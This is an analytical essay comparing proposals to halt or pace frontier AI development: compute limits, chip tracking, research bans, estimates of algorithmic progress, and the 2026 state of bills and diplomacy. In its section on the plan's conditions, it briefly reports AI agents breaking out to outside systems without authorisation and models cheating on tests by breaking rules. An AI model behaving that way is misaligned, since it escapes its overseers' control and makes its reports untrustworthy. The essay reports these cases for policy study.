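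ControlAI's plan asks for more domestic regulation than MIRI's only in that it regulates more businesses. A start-up that builds an application on a licensed model would need its own licence, even if approval was automatic. MIRI's agreement has no equivalent requirement.

But the members of MIRI's agreement would also have to change their laws a great deal to move privately owned chips, monitor the factories that make them and restrict what scientists publish. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. As a precedent for permanent inspectors, they cite the two that the American nuclear regulator keeps at every commercial nuclear plant. MIRI's plan would regulate hardware and research more heavily than ControlAI's, but AI products less heavily.

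ControlAI's domestic rules are easier to start with because one country can pass them alone, whereas MIRI's agreement requires the United States and China to act together from the beginning. A plan can therefore require less diplomacy than MIRI's even if it requires more of companies.

### Inspectors or chips

Aguirre expects controls inside the chips to do much of the enforcement. In Keep the Future Human, he describes "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model. A foreign government could check the proof without visiting the site. He also describes a limit on how fast a model could run.

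Scher and colleagues do not trust such methods yet. They warn that a chip's owner could decline to install the new software, and that nobody could do much about it without knowing where the chip was. They cite an estimate that developing controls that could withstand a government's secret attempts to break them would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress since then. So they want to gather the chips into declared facilities first. If that happened, they think engineers could fit existing chips with secure controls in one or two years, and governments might then need fewer inspectors.

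The disagreement is therefore mostly about when the technology will be ready. Aguirre's version could work fairly soon against a company in a country with functioning courts, since the company would risk a lot by tampering with its chips. Between the United States and China, I would rely on MIRI's inspectors until someone had tested the chips against a determined intelligence service.

### Countries outside the agreement

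MIRI's plan makes the heaviest demands on countries outside its coalition, and the only detailed ones. If denying these countries chips were not enough, the coalition could also stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Aguirre would also restrict chip exports, but his plan has no rules on military action comparable to MIRI's. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory focus on getting the United States and China to join.

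Members would still face some restrictions. Scher and colleagues propose that chip sales between members normally be approved, but that sales of chip-making machines require the consent of the whole Executive Council. They worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. For a member that hoped to become independent of American and Taiwanese suppliers, the restriction on machines could be a bigger sacrifice than the limit on training.

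Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state that could sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Any plan that tracks chips from the factory would need a similar arrangement.

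### Differences over alignment

The plans differ over whether to exempt some laboratories and when to lift restrictions mostly because their authors disagree about alignment. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, a regulator can't reliably judge a safety case for a powerful general model, and a joint laboratory can't safely build one. A fixed limit on training doesn't require either of them to decide whether a model is safe.

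Miotti thinks engineers could learn to set firm bounds on less powerful systems, so he would let regulators approve some of them and give GUARD more freedom than private companies. Aguirre has a similar hope for tools. Barten thinks people could survive without solving alignment if regulation prevented every unsafe project, which helps explain why his group's treaty doesn't end when research reaches a set goal.

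Scher and colleagues also favor a long halt because they expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly. They add that an agreement designed for a long halt still lets leaders choose a shorter one later. This is a reasonable argument for leaving out an end date, though doing so makes it harder to persuade anyone who fears that the halt will become permanent.

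### Differences over how near the danger is

Forecasts explain surprisingly little of the gap between MIRI's plan and ControlAI's, and they don't account for the tenfold difference in compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A Narrow Path, written in October 2024, forecast a different event, the arrival of superintelligence, and put it between 2027 and 2039.

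The more important difference is which system each plan is meant to stop. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so they set their limit below the training compute of some existing models. Under that limit, it would have been illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or gpt-oss-120B, an openly released OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁴.

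No existing model had reached Aguirre's cap in March 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 reached half of it four months later. A cap that restricts no company when it is announced may therefore start to restrict some within about a year, and companies would presumably begin to lobby against it then.

Experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is, so Scholefield and her co-authors leave the question to the testers. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty because it considers stopping too late much worse than stopping too early. If extinction is a serious possibility, MIRI has the better argument, but a government that doubts that premise has little reason to accept the argument.

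### Differences over what governments will accept

Politics probably explains more of the variation in what plans demand than alignment or forecasts do. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the American government, asks for a path that "keeps America in control". It recommends renaming the country's AI safety institute the US AI Security Institute and making it a permanent, independent regulator outside the Department of Commerce. This is essentially the regulator from ControlAI's brief, presented as a matter of national strength. MIRI's agreement would be much harder to present that way because it would give China a veto over American training runs.

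Miotti and colleagues wrote A Narrow Path to work out what would actually solve the problem for at least twenty years. MIRI's team approached its agreement in a similar way, so the difference between the two groups is not simply that ControlAI thinks about politics and MIRI does not. The brief that adapts ControlAI's plan for lawmakers is even stricter in some ways, since it extends the ban on AIs improving AIs and requires a safety case even for development.

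MIRI has also made compromises. Scher and colleagues considered whether governments should dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to create a superintelligence, which would give the others plenty of time to stop it. They chose what they call a "more permissive agreement" because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought inspectors could manage the risk. They admit they may not have found the best balance.

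Aguirre and the Existential Risk Observatory made larger concessions, since companies could at first go on training models much as before.

A government could adopt one plan and switch to another later. ControlAI's compute licences would produce records of who owns and rents large clusters, and MIRI's staged approach also begins with tracking chips. Conflict would arise when a country that had licensed training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP joined an agreement that banned all runs above 10²⁴. Its companies would already have built data centres and business plans around their licences, and would fight to keep those licences.

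## Can a limit on computing power last for decades?

A limit on computing power could probably hold AI back for several years, but it is unlikely to work for decades on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The plans include several ways to address this, and those that would prolong a halt the most are also the most intrusive.

### Why chips are a workable point of control

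Chips have to come from a factory and inspectors can count them, whereas anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border in seconds. Keep the Future Human compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

Besides TSMC's factories, several other parts of the supply chain depend on only a few companies. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are easy to tell apart from smartphone chips because of their large memory, so inspectors could leave much of the industry alone. China has begun to build its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to cover.

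Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Controlling chips is therefore a good approach only while a dangerous system takes thousands of them to build.

### How fast the need for computation falls

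In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year. Their 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from about a fivefold reduction each year to less than a twofold one. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists two similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

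In December 2025, a team mostly from Epoch AI arrived at about 6 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each model. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the training computation, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

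k is the weak point because it comes from only three families of models. Llama 2 alone gives a fall by a factor of 4 each year, and Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when the team looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

A MIRI researcher's analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher tracked the least computation that had been used to train a model to that level. Between 2023 and 2025, this amount fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by a factor of about 60 per year on a weighted average.

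The rates for single levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The researcher agreed that nobody should be confident in the exact numbers. His overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The commenter accepted that 3 times a year was too low for catching up, and forecast a fall of about 13 times in a year for one level.

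Catching up may be faster because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output, and because rivals learn from one company's success that the goal is reachable. The higher rates therefore matter most if governments wait until somebody has built a dangerous system and then try to stop others from copying it. Most of the plans would impose limits before that, so the estimates of 3 to 6 are the better guide.

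Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that most of the measured progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. In that case, governments would have to restrict work on datasets too. Scher and colleagues already define the methods behind frontier models to include selecting and generating data.

### The arithmetic of a falling threshold

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the limit in MIRI's agreement, would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years, which a single H100 could do in under five hours. After twenty years it would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a third of a second on the same chip.

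Trouble would start much sooner, because MIRI's agreement lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without oversight. The table shows how long it would take before that much compute could train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Fall per year | Estimate | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 |
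| 16 times | MIRI researcher, median | 1.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI researcher, weighted average | 1.1 |

Scher and colleagues do not expect models at that level to be dangerous, so the first few years of this might do little harm. How long the limit lasts depends on how much computation a dangerous system would take with today's methods, which nobody knows. If it would take 10²⁷ FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴ would hold for 6.3 years at the older rate and 3.9 years at the newer one. A limit ten times stricter would last only about two years longer at the older rate.

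In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, makes a similar calculation for a rogue project. At the older rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader that had paused, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

Chips also get cheaper. *Keep the Future Human* cites a finding that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30 percent a year. If the computing power needed for training also fell to a third each year, the price of a given capability would fall by a factor of more than four each year.

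### Why the arithmetic overstates the problem

The twenty-year figure can't be taken literally. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each word fragment of text. With 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model of five million parameters on about a hundred books. Such a small model is very unlikely to do what today's models do with hundreds of billions of parameters, so progress would have to slow down long before the twenty years were up.

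The estimates also come from years when companies were hiring researchers and buying chips as fast as they could. Researchers test new methods by training models, and a halt would leave them with far fewer chips for experiments. For this reason, Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause.

Some of the measured progress may be a by-product of larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes most of the apparent progress in the first stage of training to a few methods whose advantage grows with scale. Each of these methods saves more computation as training runs get bigger, which looks like a steady flow of new discoveries. If training runs stopped growing, much of that apparent progress would stop too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate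 of progress may depend on scale, but they did not have enough data to test this.

However, AI systems could speed up the research. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the older rate. A discovery like that during a halt could weaken the limit before inspectors noticed.

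### Lowering the limit or restricting research

The simplest answer is to lower the limit as methods improve. Miotti's treaty, MIRI's agreement and Aguirre's caps all allow this. MIRI's inspectors would have some idea how fast to lower the limit, because they would see what developers achieved in the monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

But governments could not keep lowering the limit for long. To keep up with progress of 3 times a year, they would have to reduce MIRI's 16-chip limit to a single chip within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues mention 8 chips as a possible revision, which would offset less than eight months of progress. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

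Aguirre's proposed caps on computing power would also become less effective as AI needs less computation. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and admits that at such a rate a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Governments might then have to regulate AI by its risks or capabilities instead.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow algorithmic progress itself by restricting research. Estimates by Ho and colleagues support the need for this. In those estimates, leading models gain about 0.55 points of capability a year, and better algorithms would supply about 0.3 of those points even if training computation stayed fixed. Even a perfect freeze on computation would therefore leave more than half of the progress in place if research carried on unchanged.

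ControlAI's direct bans on capabilities do not become obsolete, because a superintelligence would be illegal even if somebody trained it on a laptop. However, inspectors would still have to find the laptop, and the fewer chips a dangerous system needs, the more a ban on capabilities depends on informants and luck. The ban on AIs improving AIs would slow automated research, but not human researchers.

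### Computation spent while a model runs

A limit on training does not cover the extra computation that reasoning models use to produce their answers. Aguirre estimates that o3 used up to 10²² FLOP on a single puzzle, as much as the largest training run that MIRI would leave unmonitored. During a halt, people could keep using existing models in this way and look for techniques that get better results from them.

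Aguirre's cap on the speed of running models would not stop a patient user from running a smaller system for months.

MIRI's agreement deals with the problem less directly. It restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, and according to the commentary, the ban should also cover the algorithms for running them. But the agreement's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting, which leave a model's parameters unchanged. A team that found a much better way to make an old model reason might therefore argue that its work was legal, at least until the Technical Body clarified the rules.

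Enforcement would also be harder. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can tell fairly easily whether somebody is training a new model, but not whether an existing model is helping with forbidden research. Many AI companies already monitor what their users ask, for example to catch people trying to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how much they miss. A government would need this monitoring to work on every large cluster in the world.

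This is a good reason to start a halt early, while existing models are still too weak to contribute much to dangerous research.

### The cost to scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues accept the research ban only reluctantly. They hope it would do negligible damage outside AI, even if it had to be fairly broad within it.

Their closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would face the same constitutional question in a much larger field. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people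 attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. This is a more attractive precedent because the scientists set the limits themselves. But no company's main business depended on those experiments, whereas AI companies compete to find better methods.

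### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics also object that governments would have to spy on people to enforce the limits. *Keep the Future Human* replies that a cap on computation needs the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. The chips could report how much computation they do without revealing anyone's data or models, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software. This is a good answer for data centres, but it becomes weaker as faster chips bring smaller clusters under the rules.

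A limit on computing power does not solve the problem of research into better algorithms. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself", and much worse than what a limit on chips requires. He is more optimistic about enforcement within one country, because a government that seriously tries to stop a kind of research can usually deter most people. But rival governments would also have to check each other for secret programmes, which he considers much harder.

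Carlsmith also worries about who would control AI development. Within a country, a regulator can approve a company's system without building AI, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft without making them. Rivals such as the United States and China have no neutral body to do this. If inspectors had to study a new system's methods before approving it, each country would fear that its secrets would leak to the other. Any leak would also help illicit projects catch up, which would shorten the pause. Governments could avoid this by merging their work into one project, but that would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

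MIRI's agreement postpones most of this problem because it bans frontier training. The problem would return when governments wanted to end the halt and build more powerful AI.

Carlsmith replies that unrestricted development could concentrate power too, as do Scher and colleagues. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving the powers an expiry date. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal authority and joint control by several countries. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, but this will do little to reassure people who think it does too much of both. The proposed safeguards are more useful, although an expiry date fits badly with a halt that may have to last for decades.

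Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition that controlled chips could be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophic AI system for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He thinks a pause of several decades may fail because algorithms are hard to restrict. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, so a pause that eventually failed could still be worthwhile.

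Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, but they admit this may not be practical. If governments came to suspect a hidden project was close to superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

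## How many of the conditions were met by late 2026?

By the end of November 2026 no government had adopted A Narrow Path's bans, and no treaty limited the training of AI. Developers were openly doing some of what the plan forbids. But a ban on superintelligence, which in 2024 was demanded mostly by small campaign groups, had become the subject of bills in the British Parliament and the US Congress.

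### One lawmaker at a time

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan of 2025 gives the Compendium's readers something more specific to do than talk to their friends. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the abilities that lead to it. They then explain the danger to everyone with a part in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. ControlAI wants countries to pass national laws first and expects those laws to build pressure for a treaty.

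ControlAI explains its reasoning in an essay reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP*. It criticises organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour and hope a government or company will act on the results. It argues that even perfect tests would not prevent extinction if nobody had worked out what to do when a model failed one.

The campaign began in Britain, where more than 20 parliamentarians supported it in under three months, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three employees had done most of the work. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the organization had briefed 279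 lawmakers worldwide by March, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices.

All these figures come from ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author disclose that their group collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. The parliamentary record independently confirms that the campaign reached Parliament, but not how many briefings it gave. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard (2026). Baroness Foster also thanked it, and noted that this was the Lords' second debate on the subject within a month.

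The 125 signatures are also weaker support for a ban than they appear. The signatories call superintelligence a danger to national and global security, but they ask only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes their statement as a way to raise awareness before the group turned to the case for prohibition.

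lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast. The most instructive comparison is with the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law. It won the signatures of 412 MPs, 64 percent of the House of Commons, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the launch. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so it had about 46 MPs, or 7 percent. Signing the Big Ask's motion took less commitment, and climate change was a familiar subject, but ControlAI was still a long way from a majority.

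ControlAI had also made little progress with ministers, who decide most of what becomes law in Britain. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done "safely and controllably". Because both conditions must be met, scientists could not end the ban alone, even if they solved alignment.

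The Statement's more than 134,000 signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* also lists former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. People who agree on little else could sign because the Statement leaves out the issues that divide the plans, such as compute thresholds, inspections and who judges whether there is a consensus.

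Legislators have found it useful for the same reason. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to an American bill against building new AI data centres, quotes the Statement and the 2023 pause letter to support the bill.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain held the G20 presidency in 2027. This letter is a better measure of British support for a ban than the 125 earlier signatures. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach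 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A bill from an ordinary MP rarely becomes law without government backing.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as an AI able to seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This definition is much closer to MIRI's than to A Narrow Path's. A program that did every office job better than people would be legal unless it could also overpower the state, although the bill would let the government restrict "precursors" to superintelligence. ControlAI has evidently accepted a narrower ban to give lawmakers something they can defend as a national security measure.

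The American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in late September. It defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That covers AGI as most people use the term, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some existing chatbots. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which resembles the power to dissolve companies proposed in *A Narrow Path*.

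The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the level at which ControlAI would require a licence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Unlike the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, the pause would end when the regulator was ready, whether or not alignment research had progressed.

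The House and Senate versions were still in committee when the Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. The bills lapse with the old Congress in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override his veto of a ban, 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

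Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to pass popular measures such as whistleblower protections, or to attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily veto. He doubts a supermajority for slowing AI down will form without another shocking incident. If one occurs, he expects the slogan to be "ban superintelligence", because it is easy to explain.

### The four conditions

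Developers have broken the condition on AIs improving AIs. A Narrow Path forbids AI from playing a major role in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index in which its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic notes that people supervise this work and that its own models made the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain, but even half of it would be a major role.

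No one has shown that the runaway process the condition was meant to prevent has happened. In November Burnham read MPs a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this accelerating. It called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could ever do the work without people. Wiblin cites a new report from METR, which tests AI systems, among the evidence that full automation of AI research may be possible as soon as 2027.

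The condition on breakout was not met either, because AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026. The condition covers what a system can do, so a developer could not excuse a breakout as an accident. Under the plan, outside inspectors would have decided disputed cases, but developers still decide for themselves whether their systems are safe enough.

The industry has hardly begun to meet the condition on unbounded AIs. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes companies releasing models they admit they may be unable to control. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

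Hubinger was talking about future systems, but there is also evidence about present ones. The AI Security Institute has studied what it calls cheating, when a model does something outside its assigned task or breaks a rule. According to Mondaq, the research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve. A developer that can't rely on its model to follow the rules of a test has no basis for saying what the model will never do for a customer.

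The limit on general intelligence is the hardest to check. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he was right, Astra may be close to the limit without having crossed it, because AGI usually means AI that matches people, and A Narrow Path bans AI that surpasses them. The plan includes a test for such cases, a comparison with remote workers, but governments have not made it a legal standard.

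### What exists in place of the institutions

Several governments have made rules for advanced AI, but these fall well short of the system that A Narrow Path describes.

| What A Narrow Path requires | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large training runs | The EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models and restrict or recall the models | Developers do not need approval before training |
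| Outside inspection | Illinois's audit law; the White House accord, in which leading companies promised internal controls and outside auditors | The law covers one state, and the accord is voluntary |
| A national regulator that can stop training | A British parliamentary committee's proposal | Parliament has not passed it |
| A treaty | A US–China dialogue on AI; Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" | Neither sets a limit on training |
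| An international inspectorate and a joint laboratory | None | |

The British committee's proposal comes closest, though it does not ask for a ban on superintelligence. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee's November report calls for a regulator that could pause high-risk training, block or delay a model's release, and require independent checks of a developer's safety claims. The regulator would be separate from the AI Security Institute, which would supply technical evidence. ControlAI wanted to turn the institute itself into the regulator. The committee's arrangement seems better, since developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them.

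The United States has moved further from licensing, with an executive order that rules out requiring developers to get a licence before they release new models. The American counterpart of Britain's institute has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is far too little for the permanent, independent regulator that ControlAI asked Washington to create.

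Diplomacy has advanced but has not yet produced binding limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States also announced a channel for reporting incidents. These steps resemble the first stages of MIRI's timetable, in which the two governments set up secure channels before negotiating limits. But those stages also include chip tracking, which would let each country see much more of what the other was doing.

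Burnham wants the G20 to sign the Manchester Compact at its November 2027 summit. The compact would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, reporting risks and incidents, letting independent experts check developers, and keeping AI from bad actors. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also promises new international standards for discussion. Two months after refusing to support Sobel's bill, the government had adopted the bill's concern about losing control of AI but not its remedy. A compact on these terms could still be valuable, because every plan needs countries to accept outside checks.

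### The developers' turn towards slowing down

The biggest change in 2026 came from the AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for pacing. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on the subject, according to a reader's comment on a post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

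OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office complained in a press release that the companies had taken no meaningful steps to honour earlier promises to halt when their safeguards fell behind. The delays weaken that complaint, but each company chose when to stop and decides when to resume.

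Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation as well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his main proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor
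- safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further

He also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In 2023, Miotti and Wasil had made a similar complaint about voluntary company policies. A compulsory assessment before training and a government veto would together come fairly close to ControlAI's licences, if the regulator were strict.

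The rule on self-improvement shows how much disagreement remains. A Narrow Path forbids a company to use one model to build the next, whereas Amodei would allow it after two or three months. That wait is far shorter than the plan's twenty years. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI has great benefits, that developers can make it safe, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

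Miotti overstates his case when he answers that slowing down would do "nothing" about the threat of extinction. If alignment is a research problem, extra months give researchers more time to solve it. MIRI's team accepts that even a pause it considers too short might reduce the risk substantially. Miotti's objection is much stronger if the delays end on a schedule, whether or not the researchers have succeeded.

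In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says the underlying disagreement is that Amodei has to assume careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. thezvi thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. In his view, Anthropic sets a good example for its competitors but also gives them another reason to race.

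Even modest pacing may be hard to make compulsory. The AI Futures Project wrote that the American government could already require it, but a reader replied that no existing law clearly gives an agency that power. Writing the detailed rules would take another 12 to 24 months after Congress passed a new law, and the reader estimated four to six years for the whole process. Another reader pointed out that Congress passed laws within days of the September 2001 attacks. But a competent regulator can't be set up that quickly, even in an emergency, which is a good reason to create one early.

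### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a less restrictive successor to these plans. It is written as a history of the years to 2040 in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains and praises it, but the blog's author is not impartial, because he wrote some of Plan A's text.

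The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China that doesn't require either to trust the other. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones from sales records and power use. They would then move the chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could check what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. China might agree because it shares American fears about AI and is behind, so it would benefit from an agreement that kept the two countries level.

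Plan A resembles MIRI's agreement up to this point, but it would use the inspections to keep frontier training to an agreed pace, not to stop it as MIRI would. Companies would keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling, which the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people. Enormous numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment and most of humanity's other problems. Once people were certain that the AIs were aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the AIs control of matters such as nuclear weapons and later let them build superintelligence.

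The planners have three main reasons not to wait longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals did in 2026. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary academic hardware. The auditors might also miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

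That last estimate may be optimistic. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed every eight months, as they did at the older rate, a project with 1.5 percent of the leader's computing power could take about four years to match a leader that had stopped. Winning would require more than matching, and under Plan A the leaders would keep advancing. A small secret team would also probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry has, but the margin depends heavily on how much more slowly.

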